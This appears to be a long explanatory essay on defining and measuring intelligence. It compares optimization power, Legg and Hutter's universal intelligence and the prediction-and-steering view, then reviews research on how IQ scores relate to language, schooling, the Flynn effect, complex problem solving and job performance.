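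Yudkowsky replied that he didn't equate intelligence with the raw number of bits an agent scores in an arbitrary domain. He defines it as "efficient cross-domain optimization". "Cross-domain" means the agent can reach its goals in many different kinds of situation, which excludes a program that only plays chess. "Efficient" means it does so without using many resources. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, adopted this as its working definition in *What is Intelligence?* and wrote it as optimization power divided by resources used. MIRI reasoned that if two agents get equally good results but one needs far more resources, the other seems to be acting more intelligently.

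Dividing by the resources used solves the problem of the billionaire, whose palace used up a fortune. It works less well for the thief whose accomplice gave him the code to the safe, because he spent almost nothing and so looks brilliant. We could count the code as a resource, but then we would also have to count everything else that agents know, including what they learned at school. Requiring success in many domains works better here, since the code to one safe is useless everywhere else.

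Dividing by the resources used also causes problems. Suppose one machine achieves 20 bits using 1 kilowatt-hour of electricity, and another achieves 40 bits using 100. The second hits a target about a million times smaller, but the definition makes the first 50 times as intelligent, because it gets 20 bits per kilowatt-hour and the second gets 0.4. Harder targets will often lower the score in this way. An agent that guesses at random needs about 1,000 attempts to get a 10-bit result and about a million to get a 20-bit one, so its score per attempt falls from about 0.01 bits to 0.00002, even though its method hasn't changed. The ranking also depends on whether we divide by energy, time, money or memory, and there is no obvious way to combine them.

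In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter reject dividing a measure of intelligence by the resources used. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human because its brain was smaller. They treat efficiency as a separate and important property. This seems the better choice for the argument about AI risk, because a system that could outmanoeuvre every government would be just as dangerous if it needed a large data centre. Its efficiency would matter for other reasons, such as how many copies its owners could afford to run.

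Hanson suggested using production functions from economics instead. A production function gives a system's output for each combination of inputs, so we can ask how much the output would change if we changed only one input. Researchers already do this when they study how people's work varies with IQ. Hanson admitted that he didn't know how to extend the method to arbitrary systems and tasks. Yudkowsky doubted that it could be done, because some outputs, such as a scientific hypothesis or a rescue plan for the economy, have no market price.

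MIRI concedes that its definition is vague. In a footnote, it suggests making it more precise by fixing a standard set of goals and a standard set of environments, and giving more weight to those we care about. An AI's ability to do science would count more than its ability to paint abstract art, and success in the solar system would count more than success inside a black hole. Legg and Hutter had already proposed a similar mathematical definition, but its weights were meant to be independent of human concerns.

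### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and summarized them in one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." Bostrom uses the word in a similar sense. Legg and Hutter spend most of their paper expressing this definition mathematically.

On each turn, an agent sends an action to an environment, which returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In one example, the environment tosses two coins each round and rewards the agent for correctly guessing the number of heads. Always guessing "one" works half the time if the coins are fair. A better agent keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. Like the treats people use to train animals, the reward conveys the goal without language.

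The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer program could simulate and in which the total reward can't exceed 1.

V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in the environment, averaged over everything that might happen, so an agent gets no credit for a lucky accident. Legg and Hutter describe a game in which a stranger repeatedly offers you $10 and you can answer yes or no. After a dozen rounds, "yes" is clearly the intelligent answer, but in the thirteenth round the stranger will shoot anyone who gives it. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern may answer "no" and survive. Over all environments, though, the player who learns from experience does better.

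K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit. The weights have to shrink somehow, because there are infinitely many environments and the total must be finite. Legg and Hutter chose this rule to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. They note that IQ tests also reward this. On such a test, the correct next number after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, even though the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers and gives 58 as the fifth.

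To see how the weights work, suppose the only environments are an easy game with a 3-bit program and chess with a 20-bit program (the real one would be much longer). A chess specialist that gets the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing in the easy game scores 2^(−20), or about 0.000001. A simple learner that gets 0.8 in the easy game and nothing at chess scores 0.8 × 2^(−3) = 0.1. For this reason, Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, below a crude program that usually repeats whatever has worked before.

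This definition handles some of the earlier problems well. Knowing the code to one safe helps in only about one in a million of the environments that contain such a safe. Wealth gives Hanson's billionaire no advantage, because an agent enters each environment with only its way of choosing actions. Different agents also face the same tests, so no one has to estimate what would have happened without a given agent.

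Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can work out K for every environment. So Legg and Hutter present universal intelligence as a definition rather than a test, and suggest approximating it by generating environments at random and trying the agent in each. They say they don't know how well a human would do. People would probably cope with very simple environments, but much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses, and some machine learning programs might not be far behind. An agent's universal score could therefore be a poor guide to its power in the actual world.

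### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A task that takes one line in one language may take a page in another. To define K, Legg and Hutter have to choose a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and each machine has its own language.

The choice of machine hardly matters for many purposes, because a translator lets one machine run another's programs, so K changes by at most the translator's length. But an environment's weight depends exponentially on K, so a 20-bit translator can make the weight about a million times larger or smaller. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that switching machines can change which of two agents scores higher, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine is simple.

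The computer scientist Bill Hibbard proved in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (2008) that, without some such restriction, for any environment there is a reference machine that makes the score depend almost entirely on that environment. His machine runs the favoured environment when it receives the one-bit program "1", which gives that environment a weight of 1/2. Every other environment needs a program that starts with a long string of zeros. If the string has 21 zeros, all the other environments together weigh less than one millionth. If the favoured environment is chess, Deep Blue scores close to the maximum, and the crude learner that previously outscored it is near the bottom.

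Hutter himself later published a stronger result with Jan Leike in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They ask what happens if AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest possible universal intelligence score, uses one reference machine and we score it with another. AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen, weights each one by 2^(−K), and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run it.

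Suppose AIXI's machine has a very short program for an environment that works normally while the agent does nothing, but gives it zero reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI will start out almost certain that it lives in this environment. Doing nothing will never produce evidence against that belief, so AIXI will keep doing nothing unless it expects almost no reward from it. On an ordinary reference machine, this AIXI scores about the same as an agent that does nothing. Leike and Hutter can make it follow almost any other habit in the same way, including habits that bring its score as close as they like to the minimum. They can also change the scoring instead of the agent, so that doing nothing gets nearly the highest score. They conclude that universal intelligence is "entirely subjective".

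Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and no one would choose one to measure anything. But they know of no satisfactory definition of a natural machine. We could require that the machine's programs have a short translation into some standard language, but then we would have to choose that language.

Giving every environment the same weight also fails. Hibbard shows this for environments that have a fixed number of states and never return to the same state, a condition he thinks the physical universe meets. Every agent gets exactly the same score, because for each environment that rewards a given choice there is another that punishes it. Past experience then doesn't help predict the future, so learning is useless. A measure can only tell agents apart if it favours some environments, so someone has to decide which ones.

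Even with a sensible machine, we can question the decision to favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet the score depends almost completely on the rest. Hibbard adds that Occam's razor is a reason to prefer short answers, but the programs here are the questions, and longer ones are harder. He proposes writing the environments in an ordinary programming language with numerical variables, and setting minimum and maximum lengths, so that they resemble the physical world more closely. The measure would then no longer be independent of human concerns, but that seems a small loss if we want to know what an agent could do in our world.

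### How much better is the outcome?

Yudkowsky's measure uses only the ranking of outcomes. An agent that gets the second best of three outcomes scores 0.58 bits, whether that outcome is nearly as good as the best or barely better than the worst. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* looks for a measure that also accounts for how much better one outcome is than another.

The ability to steer outcomes is hard to measure because the strength of a preference has no natural unit. Economists represent preferences with a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Doubling all the numbers or adding ten to each doesn't change the choices they describe, so it shouldn't change a good measure of this ability either.

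One candidate in the post measures the utility of each outcome relative to the worst one, then calculates what fraction of the utility expected by default comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. Rescaling the utilities doesn't change this fraction. However, adding an imaginary catastrophe that has no chance of happening changes the worst outcome, and therefore the agent's score. Another candidate draws on work by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, who showed how to translate a utility function into a probability distribution. The translation is sound, but it makes each extra bit equal to an extra unit of utility, so doubling the utilities doubles the agent's score. The post ends without a measure that meets all its requirements.

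One reader replied that a ranking may be enough. A process such as natural selection only has to move things up a ranking, but an agent that chooses between gambles also has to know how much better one outcome is than another. It needs this to decide, for example, between a 70 percent chance of something good and a 60 percent chance of something better. On this view, Yudkowsky's measure is adequate for optimization in general, and utilities matter only for agents that plan under uncertainty, though these are the agents that most worry people about AI.

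### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define intelligence without a formula, as the work of predicting the world and steering it. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, on their website, compares intelligence to engines. A rocket engine, an electric motor and a hamster in a wheel have almost nothing in common inside, but all turn some other form of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that does the work of prediction and steering counts as intelligent, whatever it's made of.

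They argue that we can score predictions objectively. Suppose a forecaster believes there is an 80 percent chance of rain. If her score is the probability she gave to what happened, she averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 when she reports her belief honestly and 0.8 when she claims to be certain of rain, so this rule rewards overconfidence. If her score is instead the logarithm (base 2) of that probability, she averages −0.72 when she is honest and −1.34 when she claims 99 percent. Claiming 100 percent risks an infinite penalty. The logarithmic rule also gives the same total score whether we ask about rain and wind in one question or two. Developers use this rule to train AI models to predict text.

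Good predictors tend to agree because there is only one reality to predict, but good steerers can aim for different outcomes. If Alice likes pepperoni pizza and hates pineapple, and Bob's tastes are the reverse, a pineapple pizza shows that Alice steered badly or that Bob steered well. Yudkowsky and Soares support this with a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Roughly, it says that an agent either wastes opportunities or behaves as if it has probabilistic beliefs and a utility function. We can check the beliefs against the world, but the utility function can be anything. So an AI's predictions should improve automatically as developers make it more capable, but its goals won't automatically move towards ours.

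Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that prediction and steering overlap in practice. To predict well, a scientist has to design experiments, obtain stronger magnets when the first ones fail, and decide what to think about next, all of which involve steering.

Critics have complained that the book appeals to formal results without naming them. The website names them, but they don't provide a measure of intelligence. The logarithmic rule scores answers to a given list of questions. It provides no way to compare skill at predicting share prices with skill at predicting the weather, so a general score for prediction would need weights, just as universal intelligence does. The theorem describes agents that never waste an opportunity, but it doesn't provide a scale for those that do. Measuring how well an agent steers would still require something like optimization power, which has the problem of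 choosing a baseline.

People and foxes, like computers, predict and steer, and computers might have turned out to be bad at both. Another complaint, that the definition is circular because it amounts to saying that intelligence is whatever computers do, is therefore unfair.

A better objection is that the definition covers things that don't seem to have minds. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the stock market predicts better than almost any individual. Markets arguably steer as well, since they direct money towards companies that investors expect to do well. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept that markets are intelligent in their sense, because they don't mind if people use the word differently elsewhere. Their argument is about what a system can bring about, and markets bring about a great deal. But the example shows that a system can predict and steer without having a single goal of its own,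 so we can't infer from a system's competence that it has one.

### How these measures differ from IQ

In Kovacs and Conway's example, the lone survivor of a meteor strike has no g and nobody to be ranked against, but she could still open a safe and score the same 19.9 bits as before. Legg and Hutter avoided an IQ-style scale because it depends on the comparison group. Some machines may perform many orders of magnitude better than others, and new technology keeps changing the group, so a machine's rank could fall every month even if the machine stayed the same. Unlike IQ, absolute measures can also register a general improvement. If everyone became better at reaching their goals, their optimization power would rise against a fixed baseline.

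These measures also require a goal, whereas an IQ test uses an answer key. A bored child who wants the test to end may steer toward that outcome very well by ticking boxes at random, but will get a low IQ score. Yudkowsky's measure would score the child by the child's own ranking of outcomes. Universal intelligence is closer to an IQ test in this respect, because the environment supplies the reward that the agent has to pursue. It measures how well a system could pursue goals set by someone else, and a system might do that well even if it wants nothing when no one has set it a goal.

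None of these measures requires a population to compare an agent against, but without one, someone has to choose the baseline, the reference machine or the list of things to predict, and different choices can reverse the ranking of two agents. IQ testers also have to choose which tests to include, but they can check their choice against results from people. Varied batteries rank people in much the same way, but there is no guarantee that they would rank machines as consistently.

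## How much do IQ tests depend on language and schooling?

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is one of the most widely used IQ tests. Its publisher, Pearson (2025), lists 20 subtests for the current edition, in five groups: verbal comprehension, visual-spatial ability, fluid reasoning, working memory and processing speed. Only four of the 20 test verbal comprehension, and only two of those, Similarities and Vocabulary, are among the ten subtests used to calculate the main index scores.

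Language and schooling also affect scores on tests outside the verbal group. Arithmetic, which Pearson counts as fluid reasoning, consists of word problems that people solve in their heads. The digit memory tests need no vocabulary beyond the numbers, but they are easier for someone who has used numbers every day since childhood.

A rough measure of how much a subtest depends on a particular culture is how many of its questions test makers have to change for use in another country. Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013), in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, used this count, averaged over 13 countries, for an older Wechsler test. They attribute the figures to the adult scale, but the book they cite is about the children's version, which has very similar subtests.

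| Subtest | What the person does | Questions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Defines words | 35% |
| Information | Answers general knowledge questions | 22% |
| Comprehension | Explains social rules and everyday practices | 15% |
| Similarities | Says how two things are alike | 9% |
| Arithmetic | Solves word problems mentally | 8% |
| Block Design | Copies a pattern with coloured blocks | 1% |
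| Digit Span | Repeats strings of digits | 0% |
| Coding | Copies symbols that stand for digits, against the clock | 0% |

### Why do knowledge tests have high loadings?

Kan and colleagues found that the more culture-dependent a subtest was, the more variance it shared with general intelligence. The correlation across the 11 subtests was 0.83 for the adult scale and 0.82 for the children's. This is surprising if, as Arthur Jensen held, tests load on g to the extent that they are mentally demanding. That should favour abstract puzzles over the tests at the top of this table. Defining a word, for example, takes little thought if you know it, and thinking harder won't help if you don't.

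The usual explanation is that people learn most words by working out their meaning from context, so of two people who read the same books, the better reasoner will end up knowing more words. Kan and colleagues think this explanation is incomplete. They argue that if knowledge depends on reasoning plus other things, such as a good school, those other things should weaken its correlation with g. Knowledge tests might then have g loadings close to those of reasoning tests, but they shouldn't have higher ones.

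They propose a feedback loop instead. Children who learn easily tend to end up in demanding surroundings, where they learn more of what their society values, and this makes further learning easier. On this view, a high g loading partly reflects what a society asks its members to learn. The theory resembles mutualism, the model in which abilities help each other grow, and Han van der Maas worked on both.

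The feedback loop would also explain why, surprisingly, the more culture-dependent subtests tended to have higher heritability in twin studies of adults. Heritability is the share of the differences between people that researchers attribute to genetic differences. In the one study that followed the same twins from childhood, the heritability of verbal IQ rose from 0.46 to 0.84, while that of non-verbal IQ rose only from 0.64 to 0.74. If people's genes influence which surroundings they seek out, twin studies usually count the effects of those surroundings as genetic, so a heritable score can still depend heavily on culture. However, the correlation between heritability and culture-dependence was only 0.40 in adults, and in children it was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

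The finding about loadings may be flawed, because Kan and colleagues estimated each Wechsler subtest's loading from the first principal component, the weighted total of scores that captures as much of their variance as possible. This total gives more weight to whichever kind of test the battery has most of, and six of the 11 Wechsler subtests came from the verbal scale. Suppose that eight tests all truly load on g at 0.56, so that tests of different kinds correlate at 0.31. If four of the eight are verbal and correlate with one another at 0.64, the first principal component will give them loadings of 0.80 and the other four 0.54. The verbal tests would look like better measures of g only because there are more of them.

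But Kan and colleagues also analyzed 42 tests from several batteries, taken by 126 pairs of adult twins. In that analysis they used a general factor that sat above the narrower ones. They sorted the tests into culture-dependent and culture-reduced in several ways. Each time, the culture-dependent tests shared more variance with g, and the difference was nearly always statistically significant. So the pattern is probably real, even if the Wechsler figures exaggerate it.

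Vocabulary is a good clue to how well people reason because most people learn words in roughly the same way. It would be a bad clue for someone who had memorised a dictionary, and a language model is more like that person than like an ordinary reader.

### What does a year of school add?

IQ scores predict school results very well. In *Intelligence and educational achievement* (2007), Deary, Strand and colleagues followed more than 70,000 English children who took a battery of mental tests at 11 and national examinations at 16. The correlation between g at 11 and a general factor of examination performance at 16 was 0.81, so they shared about two thirds of their variance. Of the children with average g, 58 percent got good grades in at least five subjects, compared with 91 percent of those one standard deviation above average and 16 percent of those one standard deviation below. Differences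 in g accounted for 59 percent of the variance in mathematics results but only 18 percent in art and design.

Such a correlation could arise because abler children learn more at school, or because schools teach what the tests cover. We can't tell which from the order of events, because the children had already spent years at school when they took the first tests. To separate the two explanations, researchers need differences in schooling that don't depend on the pupils' ability.

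Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, combined 28 studies of this kind, with 615,812 participants. Some of the studies compare children born just before and just after the cutoff date for starting school, who are practically the same age but differ by a year of schooling. In an Israeli study of over 12,000 children, schooling improved scores on all 12 tests, and a year of school had about twice the effect of a year of age.

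Other studies use changes in the law. In the 1960s Norway was raising compulsory schooling by two years, but municipalities made the change at different times, so researchers could compare young men who differed mainly in when their area had switched. Each extra year of schooling added about 3.7 IQ points on the test they took for military service. A third group of studies tests people's intelligence before and after their education diverges, and compares those who started with the same score.

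| Comparison | Average age at the final test | Gain per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Children on either side of the cutoff for starting school | 10 | 5.23 points |
| People before and after a rise in compulsory schooling | 48 | 2.06 points |
| Adults with the same early score but different amounts of higher education | 63 | 1.20 points |

The largest figure needs the most caution. Nearly half of its results (38 of 86) come from tests of reading, arithmetic and other things that schools teach directly, compared with 8 of 56 for the other two designs combined. The children were also still at school. A child who has spent a year learning to read should do better on a reading test than one who hasn't, and some of that lead may disappear when the other child catches up. The second figure is more informative because it comes from people whose average age was in the late forties.

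Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues (2024), in *A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect*, argue that even the smallest figure is too high. A test at age ten imperfectly predicts ability at 18. If two children both scored 110 and only one later went to university, that one was probably already more able before starting. Matching them on the childhood score therefore credits university with a lead that already existed. Eriksson and colleagues corrected for this in a large British study, and also for many adults getting nearly full marks on the final test. The gain fell to 0.4 points per year. However, the final test measured only numeracy, and treating numeracy as intelligence is a strong assumption.

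Genetic evidence also suggests that schooling and intelligence influence each other. *Education, intelligence and Alzheimer's disease* uses genetic variants associated with longer schooling as a kind of natural experiment, and estimates that each extra year of schooling raises intelligence by 0.16 standard deviations, or about 2.4 IQ points. But the method assumes that the variants don't affect intelligence in other ways, which is hard to guarantee when the two traits share so much genetic influence.

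A higher IQ score doesn't necessarily mean a higher g. Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, studied 1,091 Scots, most of whom had taken an intelligence test at 11, and gave them ten varied tests at about 70. If education raised g, it should have raised scores on every test in proportion to how strongly that test was related to g. A model in which education improved particular skills directly, with no effect on g, fitted the scores better. Education was most strongly linked to remembering a story, and had no detectable link with repeating digits backwards, sorting letters and numbers, or remembering positions in space.

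This was an observational study, so it can't show that education caused the gains, but their uneven pattern suggests that people can score higher after more schooling without becoming better at mental tasks in general. That fits the main purpose of schools, which *Education and Cognitive Functioning Across the Life Span* describes as training specific knowledge and skills. The article also gives reasons to expect wider effects, because lessons exercise memory and reasoning and teach strategies that help with tests.

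### The Flynn effect

Whole societies can also improve on IQ tests. In the 1980s the political scientist James Flynn drew attention to large rises in scores across many countries, now called the Flynn effect. Someone who performs at today's average would score well above 100 against the norms of their grandparents' generation, so test makers have to update the norms regularly.

Kovacs and Conway's figures show that scores rose most steeply on Raven's matrices, which contain no words, and only slightly on vocabulary. If better schools had simply taught people more facts, we would expect almost the opposite. The pattern also doesn't look like a rise in g, because vocabulary correlates strongly with g and should have risen with the rest.

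Flynn's explanation was that people had acquired new habits of thought. A modern child asked what dogs and rabbits have in common says that both are mammals. Someone in 1900 might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. That answer is true and more useful to a farmer, but it earns few marks on the Similarities subtest. Flynn also cited interviews that the Soviet psychologist Alexander Luria held with peasants in Central Asia in the early 1930s. Luria told them that all bears in the far north are white, named a place in the far north, and asked what colour the bears there were. Some replied that they had only ever seen brown or black bears and didn't talk about things they hadn't seen.

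These people ran farms and households in a harsh environment, so they could presumably reason. But they weren't used to taking a premise on trust and working out what follows from it. Abstract puzzles require this skill, and modern schools and many modern jobs train people in it. Researchers have proposed other causes for the Flynn effect, including better nutrition, smaller families and familiarity with tests, and still disagree about how much each contributed.

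The Flynn effect shows a limit of the table at the start of this section. Solving a matrix puzzle depends on habits that spread widely only in the twentieth century, but the puzzle counts as free of culture in the table because translators can leave it unchanged.

### Vocabulary tests and moral dilemmas

Dependence on language is a particular problem in research on intelligence and values. Much of this research uses the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, which includes a vocabulary test called Wordsum. For each of ten words, respondents choose the closest in meaning from five options. Wordsum is a convenient substitute for an IQ test because it takes a couple of minutes and the same people answer hundreds of questions about their beliefs. Researchers usually estimate its correlation with full intelligence tests at about 0.7, so about half of the variance in Wordsum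 scores is unrelated to scores on the longer tests.

Schooling can easily produce a correlation between a test like Wordsum and people's values. If years of schooling correlate at 0.5 with Wordsum and at 0.3 with tolerance of unpopular opinions, and nothing else connects Wordsum with tolerance, then those two will correlate at 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, even if reasoning ability has no effect on tolerance. Researchers can hold schooling constant, but this may remove too much, because ability also influences how long people stay at school. If clever people become more tolerant by going to university, holding schooling constant hides this effect of intelligence.

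The problem is worse when the measure of values is also a reading task. The Defining Issues Test, which the psychologist James Rest developed in the 1970s, presents written dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife. The person then rates and ranks considerations that might bear on each decision. People score well by ranking considerations of general moral principle highly, but they first have to understand these considerations, which are often abstract and awkwardly phrased.

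The psychologist David Lykken had wondered whether the Defining Issues Test, a test of moral reasoning, measured anything beyond verbal ability. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, examined this in two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5 percent of intellectual ability. They scored higher on the test than their average peers, and even higher than college freshmen four or five years older. Sanders and colleagues attributed this lead to verbal ability and found no support for the idea that the test measures something else.

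Two tests can correlate because both require verbal skill. Suppose that an intelligence test loads on verbal skill at 0.8, a moral dilemma test loads on it at 0.5, and the tests have nothing else in common. Their correlation will be the product of their loadings, 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. It arises only because good readers tend to do well on both tests, so it isn't evidence that intelligent people have better moral judgement.

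In a 1999 reply, Stephen Thoma and colleagues argued that the Defining Issues Test doesn't reduce to verbal ability, because its scores still predict other things after researchers control for verbal ability. This is the right kind of evidence, but it is weaker if the control is a short or unreliable test. Suppose the Defining Issues Test loads on verbal ability at 0.5, another questionnaire loads on it at 0.4, and nothing else connects the two, so they correlate at 0.20. If we control for verbal ability with a vocabulary test that loads on it at only 0.7, a correlation of 0.11 remains. Eriksson and colleagues found the same problem in the studies of higher education.

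Sanders and colleagues' argument is also limited, because people learn to think about morality largely by talking and reading about it. Verbal ability might help them judge better as well as understand the questions, so a correlation that disappears when we control for it could still have been real. The dispute doesn't settle whether the test measures moral reasoning, but either way, people can rank a principle highly on paper without caring about it.

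### Tests without words

Language can't explain the positive manifold by itself. In the Scottish study of people aged about 70, all ten tests correlated positively with each other, from 0.16 to 0.62. The tests included recalling stories, but also completing visual patterns, copying designs with blocks and searching for symbols. If the tests had only reading skill in common, block puzzles and symbol searches wouldn't correlate with each other. Non-verbal matrix tests are also among the better measures of g, which is why psychologists often use them with people who don't speak the local language.

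The g factor also appears outside Western countries. Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham (2019) reanalysed 97 sets of test scores from 31 non-Western countries and found a general factor in nearly all of them. This makes it unlikely that g is just a by-product of Western schooling, but it doesn't explain why scores on different mental tests correlate positively.

Finding g in two countries also doesn't make their scores comparable. Comparing them requires measurement invariance, which means that people with the same underlying ability get the same score on average, whichever group they belong to. If Luria's peasants and Moscow schoolchildren had taken the same matrix test, each group's scores might have had a general factor, but the difference between the groups would still have reflected how familiar each group was with such puzzles.

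### What do the subtests leave out?

How much of an IQ score comes from language and schooling depends on whom we compare. In the genetic study mentioned earlier, the standard deviation of schooling was 3.6 years. If each year adds 2.06 IQ points, one standard deviation of schooling adds 7.4 points, and differences in schooling account for about a quarter of the variance in IQ. If each year adds only 0.4 points, they account for about 1 percent. The low end is more plausible in countries where everyone finishes secondary school, since people there differ mostly in higher education, which seems to add least. Where some people have never been to school, the share could be much larger.

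For a question about steering outcomes, the tests' most important gap is the kinds of tasks they leave out. The examiner supplies nearly everything needed to solve each problem. The person can't run an experiment, consult an expert or look anything up, so the tests don't measure how well people notice that they lack information and find it. Most problems take seconds or minutes, and none requires someone to keep a plan going for weeks while circumstances change. People explain social rules in the Comprehension subtest, but no subtest requires them to persuade anyone, form an alliance or tell when somebody is lying.

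School exams seem to draw on something that IQ tests miss, even though they resemble IQ tests more than most things in life do. In the English study, girls and boys had the same average g at 11, but at 16 the girls did better in every subject except physics. Sixty-one percent of the girls got five or more good grades, compared with 50 percent of the boys. Deary and colleagues ruled out the girls' better verbal ability as the explanation. A likely one is steady work over several years, which subtests are too short to measure.

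## Do people with higher IQs get more of what they aim for?

Nobody has measured in bits how well people steer outcomes over their lives. The closest psychologists have come to measuring steering in a laboratory is research on complex problem solving, in which a person has to explore and control a system simulated on a computer. Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues began this work in Germany in the 1970s because they thought intelligence tests were too unlike real problems. In their simulations, many variables affect one another, some are hidden, the situation changes even if the person does nothing, and the effects of a decision may be delayed.

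The most famous simulation is Lohhausen, a fictional small town with more than 2,000 variables. Forty-eight people each served as its mayor for ten simulated years, in eight two-hour sittings. They were told to look after the town's prosperity in the short and long term, and had to decide for themselves what that required. The researchers gave each person a single score that combined objective and subjective measures of how well they had governed.

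Funke reports in *Solving Complex Problems* that neither of the two intelligence tests the mayors took correlated substantially with this score. Self-confidence did, and so did the experimenters' impression that a person seemed intelligent, although they may have formed that impression because the person was succeeding. Dörner and Funke (2017), in *Complex Problem Solving*, summarise the result as showing that success depended on staying calm and switching easily between analytic and holistic thinking, not on IQ.

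Funke's earlier chapter is more cautious. The mayors were students, whose IQs vary less than the general population's, nobody knew how reliable the score for running the town was, and nobody had repeated the study. The first two problems could easily hide a real correlation. Suppose skill at running the town correlates at 0.5 with IQ in the general population, and the students' IQs have a standard deviation of 9 instead of 15. The correlation among the students falls to 0.33. If chance also accounts for half the variance in their town scores, it falls to 0.23. With only 48 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, so a study like this would miss the real correlation about two times in three.

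Vague goals cause a different problem, because a mayor could achieve exactly what he wanted and still score badly. One mayor may have cared most about jobs and another about the town's savings, but the researchers scored both on their own idea of prosperity.

### From towns to tiny systems

Later researchers often used the Tailorshop, a simulated shirt factory with 24 variables. As *Fluid Ability (Gf) and Complex Problem Solving (CPS)* describes it, the player sets prices, wages and staff numbers each month and tries to improve the business over a year. In a 1981 experiment with 70 students, IQ correlated with performance only among those who were shown a diagram of how the variables were connected. Funke notes that the correlation tends to rise as a simulation becomes more like an intelligence test, with all the relevant information in view.

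The link between intelligence and success also depends on how much people already know. *The fuzzy relationship of intelligence and problem solving in computer simulations* used a simulation of hunger in the Sahel and found that intelligence correlated weakly with problem solving among people who knew little about the subject, more strongly among those who knew more, and less strongly again among those who knew a lot. This makes sense if people need some facts to reason with but can simply apply what they know once they know enough.

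Stadler, Becker and colleagues (2015), in the meta-analysis *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, combined 47 studies with 60 separate samples and 13,740 participants, and found an average correlation of 0.43 between intelligence and complex problem solving. The correlation did not differ significantly between kinds of intelligence test, but it did differ between kinds of problem-solving simulation, with the highest correlations for the newest kind. This evidence points against the earlier conclusion of Wenke, Frensch and Funke (2005), in a work also called *Complex problem solving and intelligence*, that intelligence and problem solving, taken as wholes, were unrelated, though some of their components might be linked.

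In the newest kind, people face a series of very small systems instead of one large one. *A longitudinal study of higher-order thinking skills* used nine of them. Each usually has up to three inputs that affect up to three outputs. The person first changes the inputs to find out what they do, and then tries to bring the outputs to given targets. Süß and Kretzschmar (2018), in *Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance*, give the separate figures from the meta-analysis:

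| Correlation between | r | Shared variance |
|---|---|---|
| General intelligence and all simulations | 0.43 | 19% |
| Reasoning tests and all simulations | 0.47 | 22% |
| General intelligence and tiny artificial systems | 0.58 | 34% |
| General intelligence and realistic simulations | 0.34 | 12% |

With a correlation of 0.43, about 64 of every 100 people with above-average IQs would also be above average at controlling the system, compared with 50 if the two were unrelated.

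Süß and Kretzschmar give two reasons for the gap between 0.58 and 0.34. Nine short tasks give a more reliable score than one long one, and nobody has useful prior knowledge of an invented system. Reliability could explain the whole gap only if the scores on the realistic task were about a third as reliable as those on the short tasks, since (0.34 / 0.58)² = 0.34. That is possible for a single run of one simulation, but a simulation with such unreliable scores would be a very poor test.

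Dörner and Funke suspect that the tiny systems have lost what made the original problems interesting. Operating a ticket machine, they point out, has little in common with making political or managerial decisions. *When Less Is Less* makes a similar complaint and adds that the evidence for these tests consists mostly of correlations with school grades. Researchers who use the tiny systems reply in *Sometimes More is Too Much* that people have judged the rival methods mostly by opinion, with few studies of what each one measures. Both sides have a point. Estimating a correlation requires reliable scores, but the task that correlates most highly with IQ also most resembles an IQ test. For steering outcomes in the world, 0.34 is the more relevant figure, even if unreliable scores make it too low.

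Dörner had hoped to find an ability that IQ tests miss, but Süß and Kretzschmar don't think anyone has found one. In their own studies, 137 students ran the Tailorshop twice and 152 managed a simulated forest. Reasoning was the only part of intelligence that helped predict success. In the Tailorshop, it helped mostly because better reasoners already knew more that was useful for running the factory. Much of the performance that IQ doesn't predict may therefore come from knowledge, confidence and luck rather than a separate talent for steering.

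### Job performance

For decades, the standard estimate of the correlation between mental test scores and job performance was 0.51, from Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's 1998 review, *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (2022), Sackett, Zhang and colleagues reviewed largely the same kind of evidence and estimated 0.31. This lowers the share of variation in job performance that test scores account for from 26 percent to about 10 percent.

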